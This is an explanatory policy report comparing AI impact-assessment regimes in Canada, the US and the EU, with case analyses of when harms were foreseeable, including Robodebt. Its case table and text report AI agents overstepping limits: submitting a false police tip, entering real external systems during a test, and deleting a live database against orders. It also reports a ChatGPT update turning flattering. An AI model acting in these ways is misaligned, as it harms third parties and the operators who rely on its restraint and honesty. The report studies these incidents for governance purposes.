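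Before deploying high-impact AI, the agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, and what the system will cost
- the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- when and how the agency will reassess the system
- the findings of a reviewer who did not work on it
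- the signature of an official who accepts the remaining risk

The last item is useful for anyone who later wants to know who could have acted on a warning.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or the setting in which people use it. It must also train operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is formally a stronger sanction than Canada's. But the agency decides whether a use is high-impact, and the public mostly sees its answers in an annual inventory, not the assessment.

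### What the US inventories left out

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The entries had no consistent identification numbers, so the researchers matched them by title, description and agency, and checked uncertain matches by hand. They found 1,332 uses of AI that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

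Between 2024 and 2025, M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum that had used the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had placed in either category in 2024, they classified 228 as high-impact in 2025. For the other 44, about one in six, agencies no longer had to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals.

In the inventory, agencies had to justify a decision that a use was "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", but they could move one straight to "not high-impact", the largest change, without giving a reason. They moved 28 uses that way and gave no reason for 18 of them. Some agencies gave little justification even when it was required. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" category, saying only that the use did not meet the definition.

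Some of these decisions were probably right, because a change of category can correct an earlier mistake. The 2025 inventory's two entries for PATTERN, a model that scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, are harder to explain. One office within the Department of Justice classified it as high-impact and another did not.

Agencies also left many questions about high-impact systems unanswered. Of the entries for systems already in use, 102 (44.9%) had no information about potential impacts, and 94 of those came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Only 18.1% of the entries for systems in use listed operator training as established. The Department of Homeland Security was already using a tool to screen job applicants' CVs, but wrote that it would identify the tool's potential impacts "during AI Impact Assessment".

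Agencies had to report on an impact assessment in both 2024 and 2025 for 26 of the matched uses. They did so in both years for 17 uses, and for the other nine they gave an answer in 2024 but left it blank in 2025. The group is small, and a blank does not prove that the agency had no assessment. Agencies also had until April 2026 to meet the memorandum's requirements, so the 2025 inventory partly reflects unfinished work.

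Blank answers can still leave outsiders without information they need. In 2024 the VA reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status, and it listed the medical data behind the score. In 2025 it left all of these fields blank. Obermeyer and colleagues could examine the care-management model partly because they knew its inputs and its target. A researcher who saw only the VA's 2025 entry would not know which inputs to examine.

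### Colorado's attempt to cover private companies

M-25-21 does not apply to private companies' own use of AI. In 2024, Colorado passed a law meant to cover some of these companies. As passed, it required many organisations that use high-risk AI, such as employers and lenders, to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

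Before Colorado's 2024 law took effect, lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 and reopened the debate about its content. The 2024 text therefore shows what they were willing to require then, but it is not a reliable guide to what a company in Colorado must do in December 2026.

### The EU's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act covers private companies as well as public bodies and divides duties between providers and deployers. Its assessment duties mainly concern "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and some medical products among its examples.

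A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act merely because many people use it. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate vehicle legislation, which the EU plans to bring into line with the Act later. A model like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

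1. identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate those risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. consider further risks that monitoring reveals after release
4. take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is much like ISO/IEC's. But Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a city has too few investigators to check a model's flags properly, the provider can warn about the shortage but cannot fix it.

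Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to draw up a plan and then actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance over its lifetime. But deployers often hold the most informative data. In the care-management case, the hospital had the health records that revealed the problem, while the manufacturer saw nothing wrong until researchers prompted it to look at its own national data. A provider whose plan covers only accuracy could comply diligently and still miss this kind of harm.

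Providers that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Authorities can also have a system withdrawn from the market.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A deliberate trial on a public road would clearly count as real-world testing. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a test like Anthropic's in January 2026, which reached another organisation's system although the company believed the test was offline. Canada's directive has a similar gap because it excludes test environments.

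### The EU's duties for deployers

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The requirement does not cover most private employers, even if they use AI to choose whom to hire.

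The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and explain its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This ties the assessment more closely to actual use than Article 9 does. For example, a provider might know that its credit model is less accurate for young people, but only the lender knows how many young people apply and what happens after a refusal.

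A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, or one by the provider, if the cases are similar. It must update the information if it considers that something has changed or gone out of date. The deployer therefore decides when to reassess, and it may never notice a change if it does not monitor its system.

The deployer sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The 2024 text of the Act does not list Article 27 among the duties that can bring a €15 million fine, so the penalties for ignoring the article depend mainly on national law. Member states can also decide whether to fine public authorities at all.

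The Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote the draft with input from the EU's human rights agency. The template turns the items in Article 27 into questions, and deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission will accept comments until 15 January 2027 and is recruiting deployers to try the template on their own systems. If it publishes the results of those trials, it will be one of the few makers of such templates to have offered that kind of evidence.

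### Separate duties for the most powerful models

The EU has another set of rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that pose "systemic risk". This is the risk that the most capable models will have serious, widespread effects on matters such as public health or safety across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

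The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The rules on systemic risk and the rules on high-risk systems cover different harms. A chatbot that worsened delusions among hundreds of thousands of users might pose a systemic risk, even though nobody sold it for a high-risk purpose. If a single lender misused a language model to score applicants, the rules on high-risk systems would apply even without a risk on that scale. Neither set automatically covers everything that can go wrong when a company builds a product around a model. For AI inside a very large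 platform, such as Grok on X, the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is the starting point.

### Why the EU postponed its rules

The European Union's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

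The EU's reason was that companies lacked technical standards on how to comply, and some countries had not set up the authorities to supervise them. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on how providers should manage quality.

The delay is understandable, because a company that has to guess what a rule means may spend a lot of money on the wrong things. But people will wait 16 months longer for protection in the listed uses and a year longer in regulated products. Some may wait much longer, because a provider that first sells a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

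Suppose two companies sell identical credit-scoring systems, one starting in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the second has to comply. The first company would apparently keep its exemption even if it then sold the unchanged system to a lender in another country, where the applicants are quite different. The imaginary loan model that worked in Boston also failed in Indianapolis without any change to its design.

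The amendment also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. Providers can then tailor monitoring to their own organisation, but regulators may find it harder to compare the results.

The new ban on AI that creates non-consensual intimate images makes foreseeability a legal test. It covers systems designed to create such images. It also covers other systems, even if the provider never intended this use, when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

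### The three regimes compared

The EU has two columns because providers and deployers carry out different assessments.

| | Canada | US federal agencies | EU providers | EU deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The department using the system | The agency using the system | The company or body that puts the system on the market | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
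| What do they assess? | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | A use that is a principal basis for a significant decision | A high-risk system, including foreseeable misuse | Their own use of a high-risk system |
| When? | At the start of design and before launch | Before deployment | Throughout the system's life | Before first use |
| What triggers a new assessment? | A set schedule, or a change in function or scope | A schedule the agency sets, or changes found in monitoring | Regular reviews and new risks found in monitoring | The deployer's view that information is out of date |
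| Who sees the result? | The public | The agency and OMB; the public sees inventory answers | Regulators, on request | The market surveillance authority; for public bodies, a summary in a database |
| What happens on failure? | Measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate | The agency must stop, unless it has a waiver | Fines or withdrawal from the market | Penalties under national law |
| When did or will the duty start? | April 2020 | April 2025, with a deadline of April 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 |

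### Whether the duties prevent harm

The Canadian and US studies examined what governments had published, not what happened to people. To find out whether compulsory assessments prevent harm, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without assessments, or trace what departments changed because of an assessment and whether fewer people were hurt. Counting published assessments cannot show this, because a department might publish a careless assessment, or do a good one that persuades it to drop a project before the public hears about it.

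Dutch public bodies already list algorithms in a national register, which gives some indication of how the EU's duties might work. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, which found that only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them.

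Article 27 did not apply at the time, so the 5% figure does not measure compliance with it. It does suggest that few public bodies will publish such an assessment unless they have to. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, which listed several assessments, seems to have been unusual.

Nieuwenhuizen also found that registering an algorithm made civil servants think about whether they could justify it, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. She called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This is some evidence that paperwork can change how officials think. That change might prevent harm, but her study did not show that it had.

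The US deadline of April 2026 also seems to have prompted some action. Afterwards, the VA filled in its missing answers on risk management for most of its high-impact uses but moved the rest to categories that did not require those answers.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security retired four AI uses, including Hurricane Score, which had helped staff decide how strict to make the requirements on individual people. In 2024 the department had listed bias and false positives as risks of the score and said that people could contest the outcome. In the score's inventory entry a year later, the department mentioned only false positives and said that the law ruled out an appeal. If the department retired the score because an assessment had found it harmful, that would provide evidence that is otherwise missing, but the inventory does not record the reason.

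## At which stage each harm could have been foreseen

Canada requires an impact assessment at the start of design, whereas US agencies need one only before deployment. The six cases suggest how much this timing matters. The table gives the earliest stage at which someone in each project could have foreseen the harm. The AI agents have three rows because the incidents had different causes, and Amsterdam's Smart Check has two because its faults became foreseeable at different times.

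| Case | Earliest stage | Information that existed | Who had it or could have got it | Would a test of the model alone have shown the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | Problem formulation | Research on lower spending for equally ill Black patients | The manufacturer, by asking a specialist in access to care | Only if testers had compared scores with illness instead of cost |
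| Uber test car | Design of the path prediction | Pedestrians often cross away from crossings | Uber's engineers and trainers | Only the unstable classification |
| ChatGPT update | Training | Earlier warnings about flattery, and staff discussion of it in GPT-4o | OpenAI's engineers and the team responsible for tone | Yes, with a test for flattery |
| Grok images | Design of the editing function | The existence of nudification sites | xAI's designers and X's managers | The images, but not how far they would spread |
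| Agents: false police tip | Design of the exercise | Randomly chosen web pages include official forms | Anthropic's staff | No |
| Agents: access to real systems | Set-up of the test environment | The environment had a working internet connection | Anthropic and its partner, with a quick check | No |
| Agents: deleted database | Design of the permissions | Human programmers also delete live data by mistake | Replit | Perhaps that the agent might ignore an order, but not that it could reach live data |
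| Smart Check: too many flags | Data | Over half the training records were "worth investigating", against about 7% of people normally | The city's engineers | No, because the test records came from the same past investigations |
| Smart Check: reversed bias | Live pilot | Very little before the pilot | Probably nobody | No |

In every row except the last, the information needed to foresee the harm existed before the system harmed anyone. In most cases it was available while people were still deciding what to build or what to connect a finished model to. An assessment just before release could have helped the hospital's patients, ChatGPT's users and the women whose photographs were on X. It would have come too late for Elaine Herzberg and for the organisations whose systems Claude entered during tests.

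ChatGPT is the only case in which testing the model alone would have revealed the main problem, and OpenAI's release process did not include that test. In most of the other cases, the missing information was about something outside the model, such as a braking rule, an internet connection or an audience. The care-management score is a borderline case, because testers would have compared scores with illness only if they already doubted that cost was a good measure of need.

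Few of the checks needed to foresee these harms were expensive, and the project teams already had most of the necessary knowledge. The main exception is the manufacturer of the care-management score, which would have had to consult research on access to health care.

Early on, though, organisations can foresee the kind of harm better than its size. xAI could foresee sexualised images but not how many people would make them, and OpenAI could foresee flattery but not how strong it would be. Amsterdam could not even predict the direction of the new bias. To find these things out, an organisation needs a limited trial or monitoring, however good its first assessment was.

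### Questions nobody asked and warnings that were overruled

Nobody seems to have asked which forms Claude might submit, or whether the people in Amsterdam's training records resembled ordinary applicants. But OpenAI's testers did say the new model felt slightly off, and Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop. Uber falls in between, because it disciplined operators it caught using their phones but still left one person alone in each car.

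An organisation that has overlooked a question needs a wider range of people looking for harms, or a better method of finding them. Buçinca and colleagues' grid of people and errors may help with that. The grid does little for an organisation that already has a warning and does not want to act on it. The response then depends on whether the warning reaches the person who decides, and whether that person has to answer it.

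The best-documented example of an overruled warning comes from a scheme with no trained model at all.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people had received in error. Software took the earnings a person's employer had reported to the tax office, spread them evenly over the period of employment, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the person did not explain the difference, the software raised a debt.

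Employers often gave the whole financial year as the period of employment, even for people who had worked for only part of it. The rule then amounted to

average fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. The rule assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200 (an invented rate), the software concludes that she received too much in each of those 13 fortnights:

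0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400

It therefore demands A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Testing the calculation would not have revealed the problem, because the arithmetic is correct. The mistake was to assume steady earnings among people who often claim benefits because their earnings vary. Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

Officials had used averaging for decades, but only occasionally and after asking employers and recipients for the real figures. They reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand. The new scheme was supposed to cover 866,857, and most of the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

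The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own staff for advice. On 7 November 2014 a policy official there wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). He added that the debts could be wrong and that he could not see how to defend them in court. On 18 December a departmental lawyer advised, more cautiously, that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". That month, Human Services staff recorded in their own analysis that averaging increased debts by 13%.

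Some of the designers had reasons to think the scheme was acceptable. They read one section of the law as permitting averaging, and their discussions with the department's lawyers left them believing that reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. But that safeguard depended on people responding, and in pilots during 2015 only about 40% of recipients made contact.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later examined how the proposal was approved. According to the overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), ministers received a document in February 2015 saying that the scheme would need new legislation. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the scheme. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet, officials had left out any mention of averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

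The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal. It also found that in 2017 a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission called both "corrupt conduct of a serious nature", but said there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, including Morrison.

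The full online scheme started in September 2016 and was soon sending out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

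Another warning came in March 2017, when a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals explicitly found averaging unlawful, as LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, recounts. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, and Human Services corrected the individual cases but kept using the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser reached the same view.

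That was five years after the policy official's email. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

The harm was foreseeable at problem formulation, and officials had foreseen it in writing, so a better method of imagining harms would have added little. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) instead recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal, and that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The anti-corruption investigators say the government has since carried out the recommendations on preparing budget proposals. Rules like these would make it harder for a warning to be lost before it reaches decision-makers, although an official willing to mislead colleagues may also ignore a rule about attaching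 legal advice.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

Six cases and Robodebt cannot show how often harm comes from something other than the model. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports, and the rest from two other public databases. Two team members independently chose the failure most directly involved in each incident, then resolved any disagreements through discussion.

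| Most direct failure | Incidents | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 58.5% | Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398), breaches of rules (227), design that encourages overreliance (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure | 196 | 14.7% | Unreliable performance (128), invented information (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% | Leaks of private information |

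The researchers measured how well the two coders agreed before their discussions, using a sample of 150 incidents. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement they observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement they would expect from chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For the type of failure, alpha was 0.67. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional.

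The four totals may be more reliable than that figure suggests. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing a breach of norms from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Either mistake leaves an incident in the same row of the table, so it does not change the totals. For technical failures to be as common as deployment failures, the coders would need to have wrongly put 292 technical failures in the top row and made no mistakes in the other direction.

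The figures support the view that most reported harm to children does not come directly from a technical fault. They do not show when the harm could have been foreseen, because the most direct cause may not be the earliest. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The coders classed this as a technical failure. But every detector makes some mistakes, and the earliest chance to prevent the harm was when the school decided how to respond to an alarm. It could have required a person to check the picture before anybody called the police.

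A harm can also be attributed to a later stage than the one at which it could have been foreseen. Snap put a chatbot into an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of deployment, yet someone could have found the problem before release by asking the chatbot the sort of questions a 13-year-old might ask. When pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images of their classmates, the direct cause was malicious use, but the app's designers had already decided not to prevent it. A coder who classified the Tempe crash by its direct cause might well choose the inattentive operator, although Uber's engineers had made the first mistake much earlier.

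The 59% in the top row shows where the last failure occurred, so it is a poor guide to how much effort should go into each stage.

### What companies had told their investors

Another way to study foresight is to look at what companies wrote before an incident. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable if they mislead. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

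The researchers used language models to sort incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand. For example, if Alphabet had warned investors about harmful chatbot output before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, that incident would count as disclosed beforehand.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
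| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Neither before nor in the next filing | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 44.8% of the incidents. The share was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. If we include the filing after the incident, these figures rise to 67% and 2%.

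To test whether this gap arises simply because companies write about some risks more than others, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. Chance matches would have produced prior disclosure for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society, a much narrower gap than the real one.

The 44.8% does not measure the share of harms that companies foresaw. A match can rest on a vague sentence about AI in general, which does not show that the company expected a particular accident. A company may also expect a harm but leave it out because it would not cost investors anything. When changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, the damage fell on the sites and their readers. Alphabet had disclosed no such risk, but someone there may still have thought of it.

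Prior disclosure was also more common when a company had supplied the AI system (58% of incidents) than when it had only deployed another company's (24%). This is worrying because deployers usually know more about the people a system affects. But large technology companies dominate the sample and say more about AI generally, which may account for some of the difference. The study also excludes companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, Anthropic and X, so it does not cover several of the cases in the first table.

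Incidents rarely led companies to write more specifically. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a change that named the technology, product or harm involved. After another 66, companies added information about the type of risk without mentioning the incident.

### Where governance documents place the risks

Laws and policies also tend to link risks to the later stages of the lifecycle. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues AI risks, used a language model to sort governance documents by the stages they covered. Risks came up most often with deployment, operation and monitoring, and less often with data collection and processing. The researchers call this a "post-hoc framing" and suggest paying more attention to risk during data collection.

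The six cases partly support that suggestion. Amsterdam's excess flags could have been foreseen from its training data, but most of the other harms could have been foreseen from decisions about purpose and design, which MIT counts as a separate stage. Mentioning deployment can also be justified, since the harm occurs at that stage and someone has to watch for it then. We cannot tell from the number of mentions whether a law requires anyone to act at that stage.

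### Hindsight and the harmless systems

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects any attempt to work out what others should have foreseen. An investigator who knows that a car failed to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle knows which of many design decisions to examine, but the engineers had to consider them all.

The best evidence that a harm could have been foreseen, rather than only explained in hindsight, is a record from before it happened. This evidence is strong for Robodebt, because the policy official described both the error and its likely consequences in 2014. It is also strong for the care-management score, because researchers had published the relevant spending gap by 1997. The evidence is weaker for the false police tip and for Amsterdam's excess of flags. Nobody is known to have predicted either one, so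 the claim that staff could have done so rests on how simple the reasoning looks now. Staff might have needed only an afternoon to compare two percentages, but they would first have had to think of comparing those two.

Looking only at harmful systems creates another problem. Suppose a company releases 200 updates, and staff raise concerns about 40 of them.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed | Total |
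|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had misgivings | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Staff had none | 2 | 158 | 160 |

Staff had misgivings about 40 updates, and eight of those (20%) proved harmful, compared with about 1% of the others. That difference would justify a quick test of each worrying update, though probably not cancelling all 40. An investigator who examines only the ten harmful updates will find that staff had misgivings about eight, and may conclude that the company ignored obvious warnings, without seeing that another 32 updates worried staff and caused no harm.

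For real companies, we rarely know the numbers in the right-hand columns. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that later caused no trouble. We also don't know how many hospitals, cities or carmakers skipped the same checks and caused no harm. Without those figures, the cases can show that a warning existed, but not how reliable such warnings generally are.

### What incident databases miss

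Larger collections do not solve this, because they too contain only harms and near misses. They also depend on what journalists notice. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for self-driving cars by comparing the press-based AI Incident Database with California's records, since companies testing the cars there must report every collision. In the period compared, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports in a month.

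The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation only to 0.199. The number of database entries in a month was therefore a very poor guide to the number of collisions that month.

Even a complete list of collisions would not measure risk, which also depends on how much people use the technology:

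incident rate = number of incidents / miles driven

If a company has 10 crashes in 1 million miles one year and 20 in 4 million miles the next, the count doubles while the rate halves. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of press-reported incidents in California stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall could have been due to chance. Chatbots and welfare algorithms usually have no public equivalent of miles driven.

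Journalists are also more likely to hear about sudden, shocking events than gradual harms. Jiao and colleagues warn that their data probably undercount children who slowly become dependent on a chatbot, because there is no single event to report. Press-based data would probably also miss a patient who never learns that a risk score kept her out of a care programme. That harm could hardly have appeared in such a database before Obermeyer and colleagues' study, even though it affected far more people than the Tempe crash.

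It is not always clear what to count as an incident. Robodebt could be counted as one incident or 381,000. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count incidents among the field's unsolved problems, and notes that definitions differ over near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts events that almost caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires harm to have occurred.

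Records of near misses may be the most useful for foreseeing harm, because near misses happen before anyone is harmed. Industries such as aviation routinely collect these records, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

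## Whether to assess the model, the system in use or the whole lifecycle

Testing the model alone would have missed the main harm in most of the earlier cases. Many researchers and policy writers still want to start with the model, because a few companies build the models that everyone else uses. Others would mostly study how people use a system and what happens to them. A third group would also assess harm from building AI, such as harm to people who label data or live near data centres. Most see some value in each approach and disagree mainly about where to put limited effort and whom to hold responsible.

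### Starting with the model

One correction to a widely used model can improve thousands of products. If the model misreads drug doses, its developer can fix the error once. Otherwise every clinic and app company using the model has to discover the error separately, and many lack the staff to do so. The developer can also examine things its customers never see, such as the training data and reward signals. For example, only OpenAI could have found out before the April 2025 release that it would make ChatGPT more flattering.

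Some abilities are dangerous whatever product the model is in. A model that can break into computer networks is a risk even if most customers use it to book hotels, because somebody else may ask it to hack. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing such abilities, builds on a proposal by Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks. Phuong and colleagues turned the proposal into tests of whether a model could hack, spread copies of itself ("self-proliferation") or reason about itself.

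Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, applies this thinking to British law. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie thinks the promise relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities when it was made, but that models are now powerful enough to justify it. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also favours upstream rules, covering the organisations that build models and control over data and computing power. He objects that product liability ignores benefits, since a company cannot escape one claim by showing that its system helped many other people.

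But model tests provide less information about harm than these proposals may need. FUSE notes that existing results often cover one ability or one company's models, and that nobody can combine them into a single profile. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that standard safety tests are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging safety in use, partly because they do not estimate how likely real harms are.

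### Studying the system in use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the best-known argument against relying on model tests. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open the attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, and the text itself is not malicious. A developer who wanted to rule out any help with phishing would therefore have to make the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners.

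They concede some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in a picture consented. They still think it is worthwhile for models to refuse all nudity, because users lose much less than they would if models refused all emails. xAI made the opposite choice with Grok.

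Narayanan and Kapoor also want assessors to estimate "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. In 2024 they judged that openly available models added little risk in finding software flaws. Models have improved greatly since then, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got into a real company's systems during a test. When an ability grows that much, the risk rises in many settings at once, and testers can measure the ability before customers get the model.

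Narayanan and Kapoor accept such tests as an early warning, but not as proof that a model is safe. They think outsiders should lead the tests, because a developer has little reason to prove that its own model is good at hacking. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that ruling out either kind entirely is unhelpful. That seems right, but assessors still have to work out which measures belong where.

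In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed assessing AI in three layers. The team worked at Google DeepMind, which develops models itself. The table applies these layers to the risk that a chatbot spreads false information.

| Layer | What assessors examine | Question about false information | Who is usually best placed to assess it |
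|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and other technical parts, such as training data and filters | How often does the chatbot state something false? | The developer of the model |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or see its output | Do readers believe it? | The company that builds the product |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Do people lose trust in the news? | Governments and independent specialists |

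Assessors can work on all three layers at once and can start before release. Before anyone uses a chatbot, for instance, assessors can study how a similar technology affected the news. Each layer can reveal something the others miss. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people believed false information more readily in a video than in text. Counting the model's errors would not show this difference. An effect on individual users may also be too small for an experiment to detect but still matter across a whole population.

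Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations available in October 2023 and found that most assessed capability. In 2025, *Safe for Whom?* still described most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses, which often fail to predict how a system performs in real use.

Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be harmless in one place and serious in another. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but could do more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and treats any claim that a component is safe as meaningless without a context of use. That is too strong, given the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

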